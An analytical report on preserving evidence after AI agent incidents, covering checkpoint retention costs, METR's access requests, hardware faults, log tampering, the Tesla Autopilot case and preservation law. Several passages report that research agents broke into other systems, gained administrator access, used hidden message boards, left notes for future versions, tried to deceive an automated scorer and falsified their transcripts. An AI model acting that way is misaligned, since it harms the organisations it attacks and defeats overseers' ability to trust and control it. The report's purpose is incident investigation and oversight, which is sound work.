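Suppose a full search costs $10 million, there is a one-in-ten chance of needing it, and keeping each set of weights for two years costs $960. The expected total cost is lowest, at roughly $62,000, when the developer keeps about 32 sets. The best number varies with the square root of the probability, so a fourfold error in the probability only doubles or halves it. Keeping 16 sets would raise the expected cost to about $78,000, and keeping 64 would raise it to about $77,000, so the developer doesn't need precise estimates.

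The formula assumes that the behaviour is equally likely to begin at any point. Developers should also keep checkpoints from just before and after each change to the training data, rewards or tools. They should keep every version that they let use tools, too. OpenAI says it trained the research model during a period when agents could reach an unintended message board and the internet through Artifactory. The first message dates from 12 May, and an earlier checkpoint, if OpenAI has one, could help show whether the board taught the model to look for other boards like it.

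Only a few of these checkpoints need their optimiser state, because re-runs and interpretability work use the weights alone. The optimiser state is useful when researchers want to repeat part of the training. Suppose a training run costs $20 million and the suspicious data appears in its last tenth. Researchers could resume from just before that point twice, once with the data and once without, for about $4 million, compared with $40 million for two full runs. Storing the optimiser state for that checkpoint would cost an extra $240 a month.

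### What METR asked for

On 28 July, METR set out the access it wanted outside investigators to have. According to The Decoder, the investigators would use this access to find out whether agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

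The staff interviews METR requested require few resources and shouldn't be delayed. The ranking below of METR's other requests is a judgement based on the costs and evidence in this section.

| Priority | Request | What it can settle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcripts and test environments | Whether the task or scaffold provoked the behaviour | Low if the developer saved them at the time |
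| 2 | Re-runs | Whether the behaviour recurs, and which conditions change it | Moderate, plus the cost of isolating the model |
| 3 | Searches of training data | When the behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Ablations, which remove part of the training data | Whether particular training data caused the behaviour | Very high |

Test environments come first because re-runs depend on them. Searches of the training data should usually precede ablations, because researchers need to know which data to remove. Whether re-runs or searches come first depends on the decision the evidence will inform. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know how it behaves now, so re-runs should come first. A developer about to train its next model may learn more from a search that reveals which tasks rewarded cheating.

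A search costs less when the behaviour leaves an obvious trace. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records from training, for unintended internet access. An initial scan looked for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If each review cost 10 cents, reviewing the flagged transcripts would have cost $920,000, compared with $48 million for reviewing all of the transcripts. Biased reasoning leaves no such obvious trace, so investigators would have to use a model to review far more of the text, or search only a sample.

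Ablations rank last only because they are expensive. They test most directly whether particular data caused a behaviour, and researchers can sometimes run a smaller version. For example, Anthropic added more alignment training to reinforcement learning and found that biased reasoning became less common in a separate test. This result supports Anthropic's proposed fix but doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

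### The locked research model

METR didn't have most of this access in its investigation of the July incident. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked their weights. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the main model and any models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been little used. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

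The late discovery on 29 July shows why developers need an up-to-date inventory of checkpoints. A forgotten copy may keep running after responders think they have stopped the model, or a routine clean-up may delete it before investigators know it exists. The inventory should record each checkpoint's location, parent model, training stage and hash. Developers should calculate the hash from the unencrypted weights, because replacing the encryption key changes the encrypted file even when the weights stay the same. They should also save file dates and access records before moving anything.

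METR's first visit began on the day OpenAI found the extra checkpoint. OpenAI said METR couldn't query the research model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Locking the model was a sensible first response, because OpenAI was still rebuilding compromised systems and other agents had already reused tools that the July agents left behind. But resampling single decisions doesn't require internet access or working tools, because researchers can give the model the old transcript and read the next action it proposes. By METR's last visit in mid-August, a small isolated system might have allowed some tests of why agents joined the attack. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to build one during an emergency. Without one, METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they had written, the method that had misled Anthropic in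 July.

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers its own incidents and is broader in several respects. It initially runs for eight weeks, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can use it to check Anthropic's reading of the model's reasoning, but they need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the resampling.

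### Keeping dangerous weights

The strongest reason to delete a dangerous model is that somebody might steal it. A thief with the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. If the chance of theft is 1 in 10,000 each year and a theft would cause $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100,000 a year, about 200 times the cost of storing the weights.

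An insurance value of around $7,000 or $8,000, as in the deleted database example, wouldn't justify keeping a checkpoint that risky. The model in that example was already in commercial use, so one more secure copy would add little risk. The developer of an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills needs a better reason to keep a checkpoint than the low price of storage.

There are good reasons to keep the original model in the July case. Investigators still don't know exactly how the behaviour arose, and deleting the model would permanently prevent them from testing explanations on it. The model is also useful for judging fixes. Anthropic found that newer models took the harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, which is encouraging mainly because Mythos 5 did so about 80 per cent of the time in the same test. Anthropic couldn't have made that comparison if it had deleted Mythos 5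 before designing the test.

The risk of theft should also fall over time, because an old model is less useful to a thief once stronger models are widely available. That favours secure storage now, with a review later. A developer could keep one encrypted copy offline, divide the key among several people so that nobody can unlock the copy alone, and run the model only on an isolated system.

Outside investigators should normally use the model on the developer's systems instead of taking a copy, because their own security may be weaker and they are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive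 information, but stolen weights would have been much more serious than a stolen access key.

Some developers also keep old models for reasons unrelated to incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The commitment protects many checkpoints that investigators might need, but it doesn't clearly cover every version that can cause harm.

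Anthropic's incidents illustrate the gap. Two of the four models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were public releases. The others were an internal research model and an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, whose January incident went unnoticed until August. If Anthropic had deleted unreleased checkpoints after six months, it could have destroyed that one before anyone noticed the incident. Developers could close most of this gap by keeping weights for at least a year if the version has used tools, and longer if it is involved in an incident.

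## Hardware and machine state

Investigators can run a saved checkpoint on other chips and read logs anywhere, so they rarely need the machine that was in use during an incident. If the logs survive, a physical part or machine image is worth keeping mainly when the hardware may have caused the incident, when it may hold the only copy of a record, or when somebody may have falsified the logs.

### Silent data corruption

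A faulty chip can produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which a defective GPU miscounted some data during training, and the program later crashed at a correct line of code. Engineers usually suspect the code in such crashes and can lose days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

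Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training, also at ByteDance, and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026). Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The overall rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a job using 10,000 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues cite figures from Meta that also work out at about one every eight days, on 16,000 GPUs. Google sees one every week or two in its clusters. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found the problem in roughly one machine in 1,000.

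An incident with a single AI agent involves far less computing. If a model runs on 16 chips for ten hours, ByteDance's rate implies about a 1 in 12,000 chance of corruption during the run. If the 16 chips are in two machines, Meta's figure implies about a 1 in 500 chance that at least one machine is defective. These are rough estimates, because ByteDance measured training and its system can't have caught every error. Random errors are also much more likely to produce garbled text than to produce a purposeful attack that lasts for days. Investigators should therefore start by treating a hardware fault as unlikely, unless the outputs are garbled, a training run has gone wrong for no clear reason, or the problem appears only on certain machines.

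### Testing a suspect chip

Device telemetry, such as temperatures, clock speeds and error counts, is of little use for finding these faults. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in any of the standard readings.

Ordinary diagnostic tests aren't much better. The manufacturer's tests, which take hours, detected only two of eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined. All eight had passed strict tests before entering service, so their faults were probably harder to find than most. On these figures, a faulty machine passes 75 per cent of the time, so if investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a machine is faulty, a pass should lower that only to 43 per cent. Restarting the machine before testing can make a pass even less informative. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every test after a restart, but the fault returned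 a month later.

A better test is to replay the original work. Engineers restore the checkpoint, run the same data through the suspect machine and a healthy one, and compare the results bit by bit. If the software always performs the same operations in the same order, a difference suggests a faulty chip. The difference isn't conclusive, because Lei and colleagues once traced a mismatch to a software bug that wrote data to the wrong part of memory.

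Zheng and colleagues report that their replay system found every confirmed defective GPU, while three offline testing tools found between 20 and 37.5 per cent. This comparison may leave out defective GPUs that the replay system missed, because all the percentages are consistent with a total of 40 GPUs, the number the replay system had identified. When the team inserted artificial faults, the system found 91 per cent of them.

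Replay has demanding requirements:

- Engineers need the same model, checkpoint, data and software, and the chips must exchange data in the same order. Running a job on 128 GPUs instead of 64 changed the results more than a faulty GPU did.
- They may need many attempts. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went differently. At that rate, it would take 149 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and some faults are far rarer.
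- They can't simply record everything. Checking the output of every operation made the job nearly eight times slower, and on two GPUs heavy monitoring made the errors less frequent.

Developers can prepare for replay by making training deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same results on healthy chips. At ByteDance this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 per cent and cut debugging time by 70 per cent.

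Engineers can sometimes find exactly what failed if they still have the chip. Lei and colleagues noticed that one GPU's errors came in groups of four at regular intervals, and traced them to a single processing unit that failed only on a particular matrix instruction. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) could compare training on healthy and faulty machines because a cloud provider gave the researchers access to machines it had withdrawn from service.

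A hardware fault usually persists after the incident. Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected was reproducible on the same GPU, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. But investigators can easily lose the record of which chip ran the computation. Without it, they may have thousands of chips to check, and somebody may repair or scrap the faulty one before they reach it.

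### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Wrong outputs can also come from the software that distributes a model's work across many machines, in which case keeping a particular chip won't help. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Effect | Evidence that distinguishes it |
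|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers meant for very long inputs | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4, in 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour | It grew after a change in load balancing on 29 August, and also occurred, rarely, on Amazon's and Google's platforms |
| From 25 August, some servers with Google's TPU chips had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious errors in code | It affected three models on Anthropic's own service, but not on other companies' platforms |
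| An update in late August exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for TPUs | The system sometimes discarded the most probable next token | It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors |

At first, the reports looked like random variation. The routing system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so some people repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Specific examples from users helped engineers separate the faults, and a short test program reproduced the compiler bug.

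That bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it until Anthropic removed the workaround in August 2025, when engineers thought they had fixed the underlying cause. They needed to know about that eight-month-old change to explain the failure. Code and deployment histories take up little space, so developers should keep them much longer than most logs.

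Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the delay was.

Developers could reduce this problem by recording the server, chip type and software version for every request, which reveals much less about a user than the conversation does. Suppose one group of servers handles 1 per cent of requests but accounts for 30 per cent of complaints. A request to that group is then about 42 times as likely to lead to a complaint as a request handled elsewhere. Engineers would know where to look without reading any conversations, though they would still need examples to find out what was wrong.

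### The computer in the Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a physical device can matter when a company says it has no record. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He looked away from the road after dropping his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

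Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcript, reports that the car took about three minutes to package its video and sensor data into one file, send it to Tesla and delete its own copy. The file, called a collision snapshot, showed what the cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides, according to a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review.

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol tried to get the data from Tesla. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* summarises his testimony that a Tesla technician told him the file was corrupted. Tesla later claimed in the lawsuit that the data could not be found, according to FlowingData (2025). But Riso had removed the computer parts from the car, and the Highway Patrol still had them in 2024, when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for them.

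The lawyers consulted a hacker known as greentheonly, who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before. Switching on the computer could have destroyed the evidence. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains that these units normally uploaded their crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion. A deleted file's contents usually stay in place until the device needs the space, and a running computer may overwrite them at any time. The hacker therefore worked from a forensic copy, which includes the space occupied by deleted files. Within minutes he found the missing data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

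Electrek credits the recovery to Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction specialist hired by the plaintiffs. The accounts are compatible if the hacker found the data and Moore analysed it for the court. Tesla had asked the judge to exclude Moore's testimony, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*.

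The data helped to show whether the car had failed to detect the danger or had detected it and not reacted. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) says that the car detected that it was leaving the drivable area, but gave no alert and did not brake. The wreckage alone could hardly have shown this. The data could not settle how to divide the blame between a distracted driver and a system that failed to warn him.

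The recovered data doesn't prove that Tesla hid evidence deliberately. Electrek describes the company's conduct as deception, and *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reports that an expert told jurors Tesla had deleted the car's data. But if every car deleted its copy after uploading it, the deletion was about equally likely whether or not Tesla was concealing evidence. The upload confirmation is stronger evidence against Tesla because it shows that the company had received the data, although it doesn't show why the company failed to produce it.

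In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In November, Tesla asked a federal appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

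Keeping the car's computer for five years required little more than storage space. It makes sense to keep robots, phones and other devices that run AI locally too, particularly when the only other copy of the data belongs to a company that may be liable. Investigators should keep such a device off the network and copy its storage before anyone starts it normally.

### Checking whether the logs are genuine

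An intruder who controls a machine, as some of the July agents did, can change its logs and the programs that write them. Several kinds of machine evidence can reveal tampering.

- A disk image is a complete copy of a disk. It may contain deleted log entries, altered programs, or file dates that contradict the log.
- A memory image is a copy of a computer's working memory. It can contain malicious code that the intruder never saved to disk.
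- Telemetry can contradict a log. If the log says that a chip was idle but its power readings show hours of heavy work, the log is probably incomplete.
- Firmware measurements are hashes of the software that starts a machine. A security chip stores them during start-up and can sign them, so investigators can compare them with the hashes of approved versions. They show whether the machine started with the expected software, but not what happened afterwards, and the next restart replaces them.

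In the deleted database example, an image can restore most of the transcript's value as evidence without containing any new information about the cause. A 20 per cent chance that somebody had altered the transcript reduced its likelihood ratio from 18 to about 6. Suppose an image reveals such tampering nine times out of ten and never gives a false alarm. If the image shows no tampering, the chance of alteration falls to about 2.4 per cent, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 15.

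Investigators need the image much less if they hold a separate copy of the log that the agent couldn't reach. They still need it if the intruder might have altered the program that wrote the entries, because that would make both copies wrong.

#### Rented machines

Many AI agents run on rented cloud machines, which go back into a shared pool when the customer stops paying. The customer then loses the machine's memory and local disks, which the provider normally wipes before another customer uses them. Network disks and snapshots survive only if the customer chose to keep them.

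The customer may also lose the chance to test the hardware, because the next rental could be a different machine. The provider probably still knows which physical machine the customer used and may have its telemetry, so investigators should request the serial numbers and telemetry straight away. They should take any snapshot before releasing the machine.

#### Accelerator memory

The memory of a GPU or other AI chip can contain the model's weights, its activations and a working record of the conversation. Little public evidence shows how much of this investigators could recover after an incident. In the best-known result, which comes from security research, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits showed in 2024 that one program could read data that another had left in a small, fast area of GPU memory. They recovered enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. The flaw affected some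 chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not Nvidia's.

In that attack, the attacker's program was listening while the chatbot wrote. An investigator who arrives later will usually find much less, because the next job overwrites the memory. The transcript is also a much easier way to recover the conversation, and researchers can regenerate the activations from a checkpoint. Copying the chip's memory is most useful when the transcript is missing or somebody may have replaced the weights. In the second case, investigators can compare the weights in memory with the approved checkpoint.

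### What each option costs

The table below compares the options for one server with eight GPUs. It assumes that each GPU costs $3 an hour, that the server has 2 terabytes of working memory and 10 terabytes of disk, and that investigators can copy 2 gigabytes a second. Storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, as before. The costs exclude staff time.

| Option | Cost for 30 days | Enough to test for | Not enough to test for |
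|---|---|---|---|
| Keep telemetry and a record of which machine did the work | Less than $1 | Overheating, outages, and problems confined to one machine or software version | Silent data corruption, most tampering |
| Copy the memory and disks, then return the server to service | About $280 | Altered software, wrong settings, deleted records | A defective chip |
| Withdraw the server | About $17,300 | A defective or physically altered chip | Causes in the model or its training |

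The telemetry figure assumes 100 readings per chip every second. At that price, developers should collect telemetry all the time, because missed readings can't be recovered after an incident. Taking an image is a reasonable precaution whenever an agent may have gained control of a machine. The image would also be enough to find a faulty permission or a broken filter, as in the database example, if those settings were on the machine.

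Withdrawing the server is harder to justify. If naming the right cause is worth $1 million and only the server can confirm a hardware fault, withdrawing it for a month is worthwhile once the probability of such a fault exceeds about 1.7 per cent. The base rates for a single agent run are well below that. A specific sign can raise the probability above that threshold, such as the same job failing repeatedly on one server and never on others. ByteDance engineers ran one training job ten times from the same checkpoint and saw errors in six of the runs, at different points. They suspected hardware because a software bug would normally cause errors at the same point each time.

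Investigators can often reduce the cost by withdrawing less equipment. Stopping a cluster of 10,000 GPUs for a day costs $720,000, while withdrawing one server for the same period costs $576. Zheng and colleagues' system first finds the suspect group of machines, so that training can restart without them within an hour. It then identifies the faulty GPU in less than another hour, while the main job continues.

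A cheaper alternative is to note the serial number, put the server back to work and test it later. Zheng and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the faults they tracked appeared around a year after the GPUs entered service, and that error rates usually rose once a fault had begun. A test six months after an incident is therefore more likely than an immediate one to find a fault, but finding one is weaker evidence that the chip was faulty during the incident.

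## Legal duties and control of the evidence

Once a lawsuit or official investigation is likely, whoever holds the evidence must usually keep what others may need, including records that would damage the holder's own case. For example, a developer may be right, for its own investigation, to put a server back into use because a hardware fault is unlikely, but if a customer is preparing to sue, that server may be their only way to prove a fault. Some laws also set minimum periods for keeping logs, even if the company thinks the logs have little value.

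### European rules on logs and altered systems

The main evidence duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

| Article | Duty | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life | Providers |
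| 19 | Keep those logs for at least six months, if the company controls them | Providers |
| 26(6) | The same | Deployers |
| 73(6) | After a serious incident, tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes | Providers |

Article 73(6) comes closest to overriding an investigator's own ranking. A provider that wants to retrain the model or rewrite the scaffold as part of its investigation must inform the authorities first, although it doesn't need their permission. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines for reporting an incident as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. A provider that wants to alter the system on the first day must therefore inform the authorities before the report is due.

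The article covers investigations that alter the system, so it doesn't clearly forbid an emergency shutdown. A team that freezes the system, copies it and notifies the authorities before starting repairs should be able to comply with little delay.

The six-month minimum would have been long enough for the July case, but perhaps not for Anthropic's January incident, which went unnoticed until August. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the period.

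None of the logging duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

Article 73 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed. It will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

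### Models that stay in the laboratory

Even if these rules had been in force in July, they would probably not have bound OpenAI. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market or into service, and the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

A separate rule, Article 55, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market, which the main July model never did.

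That reading seems right for the main model, but it doesn't settle the whole case. A small share of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The Act's preamble also suggests that a model used only inside a company can fall under the rules if it is essential to a product the company sells. METR did not investigate whether the research model contributed indirectly to commercial models, for example by generating training data.

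OpenAI could also argue that the incident wasn't "serious" as the Act defines it. The definition requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. It's unclear whether downloading four private code repositories qualifies. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, goes further. Under it, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years.

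### Legal holds in the United States

In American law, the duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a person or company should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. The company must then issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion of records that may be relevant.

A hold doesn't have to cover everything. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit.

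This resembles the ranking rule, except that a court also counts the value of the evidence to the other side. Suppose the customer in the deleted database example sues for $100,000. A court might refuse to make the developer spend $60,000 on re-runs, but it could easily justify making the developer keep the checkpoint, which costs about $40 a month. The customer's request would be stronger because only the developer has access to the model.

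Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a party should have kept but lost. A court can act under the rule only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the records and nobody can restore or replace them. The measures the court can then take depend on the harm from the loss and the party's intent.

- If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. For example, it could let the customer tell the jury about the missing record.
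- If the party meant to deprive the other side of the record, the court can tell the jury to assume that the record was unfavourable, or even decide the case against the party that lost it.

The distinction makes sense as a matter of evidence because, as with Tesla's cars, routine deletion removes good and bad records alike.

Rule 37(e) doesn't cover physical objects. If a company scraps a suspect chip, courts apply older rules, and some courts will punish carelessness more severely. State courts have their own rules. California's rules protect routine, good-faith deletion but don't remove the duty to preserve evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

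### The attorneys general's letter

In a letter dated 3 August 2026, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The letter lists eleven categories, including everything related to the intrusion, its discovery, the unreleased model, and OpenAI's internal reviews. The list also covers earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, safety policies for testing, and staff complaints about safeguards.

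OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence probably began before the letter, which isn't a court order. By 20 July, the company knew its agents had broken into another company, and it could reasonably have expected legal action. The letter mainly makes it much harder for OpenAI to claim later that it didn't know which records mattered. It also warns that failing to preserve them could lead to sanctions if a lawsuit followed.

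OpenAI reimaged compromised machines before the letter arrived. If it didn't copy the disks first, a court might have to decide whether that was reasonable. OpenAI would have a good argument that it had to remove an active intruder quickly, but the argument would be weaker for any machine it could have copied safely.

The list includes far more than an investigator would choose from a ranking. Staff complaints about safeguards do little to explain why an agent attacked Hugging Face, but they could show that managers knew of the risk. The category for the unreleased model covers all materials "relating in any way" to it, which probably includes its weights and training records.

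The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking. That request could cover re-running the July tasks to find out what triggered the agents' behaviour, even on an isolated system. The letter protects the model as evidence but discourages one of the main ways to learn from it. OpenAI could ask the states to agree to a supervised re-run.

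### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the term covers three kinds of actual harm, including death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

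The definition applies whether or not the developer has released the model, so it covers more of what happens inside the laboratory than the EU rules do. But whether the July incident qualifies is debatable. In a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, agents researched ways to deceive the automated scorer and falsified parts of their own transcripts. Someone would still have to show that this behaviour materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

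SB 53 is mainly a reporting law. It has no general requirement to save transcripts, checkpoints or machines after an incident, though a developer that redacts certain published safety documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have required developers to keep test records for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The final law follows California's more closely and appears to have no general preservation duty either. A developer could therefore lose the container in which an incident happened and still report the incident on time under either law.

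### The New York Times order

A copyright case best shows the drawbacks of a broad preservation order. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and other news publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT conversations that might show the model reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, and the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats.

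On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when users had requested the deletion or privacy laws required it. The order affected most individual users. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. Many had discussed their health, relationships or work and believed they had erased the conversations. The district judge upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end it, and OpenAI's duty to save new deleted chats stopped on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

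The parties later disputed access to a random sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the publishers wanted more. It then resisted handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for relevant conversations instead. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it, and the district judge upheld her decision in January 2026.

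OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant. If as much as 0.01 per cent was relevant, that would be 2,000 conversations, enough to estimate how often they occur to within about 4 per cent of the true rate. A sample is therefore very good evidence of how common a behaviour is, but poor evidence about any particular user, because it will probably leave that person out.

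The sample came from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024, so the order, which began in May 2025, contributed little or nothing to it. The order may still have been right when the judge made it, because nobody could yet know whether deleted chats differed from the rest. But she could have tested that with far less data. If a billion chats were due for deletion, keeping a random 1% would have given the court 10 million to study and let OpenAI erase the rest.

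### Who holds the evidence

After an air accident, investigators control the evidence, not the companies involved. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigation, makes the country where the accident happened responsible for protecting the wreckage. It gives the investigator in charge unrestricted control over the wreckage and access to all relevant material, including the flight recorders. Before the investigator takes charge, people may move wreckage to rescue survivors or remove a danger. The manufacturer's engineers can advise the investigators but don't decide what they may ask.

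Control was very different in METR's July investigation, as the table shows.

| | Air accident under Annex 13 | METR's investigation at OpenAI | Investigation by subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | The state | OpenAI | The company, which must hand over what the subpoena covers |
| Who sets the scope | The investigating authority | METR and OpenAI by agreement, with dates set by OpenAI | The government, though the company can object in court |
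| Who can withhold information from the public | The authority, within the law | OpenAI, apart from the general terms of the work | The government or a court |

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that models first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but they cover only 18 of the 92 days from the agents' first Artifactory file to 20 July. They exclude the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

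METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had added the question of whether the nature of the ExploitGym test contributed to the behaviour. This was worth asking, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test. METR didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes, and didn't see the company's report before publication.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. As a safeguard, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but METR would risk its reputation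 by making it falsely.

Government custody would be harder to arrange for a model than for wreckage, because every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. A government could hold an encrypted copy while the developer keeps the key. A thief who broke into the government's systems would then get nothing usable, and the developer could no longer destroy the evidence by deleting its own copy. The developer could still destroy the key, so a court might hold a spare.

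### Voluntary access and compulsory powers

METR defends voluntary access mainly on the grounds that it worked. OpenAI brought researchers in while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions and gave them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. METR used its first two drafts to point out gaps, and OpenAI then supplied more data. METR argues that this set a strong precedent.

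The timing supports this argument. METR began work on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena on 24 August, 35 days after that discovery (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California later served one too, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

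Voluntary access also affects what investigators write. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it worried a damaging report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says this influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this influence, though the disclosure is also the best evidence supporting the critics.

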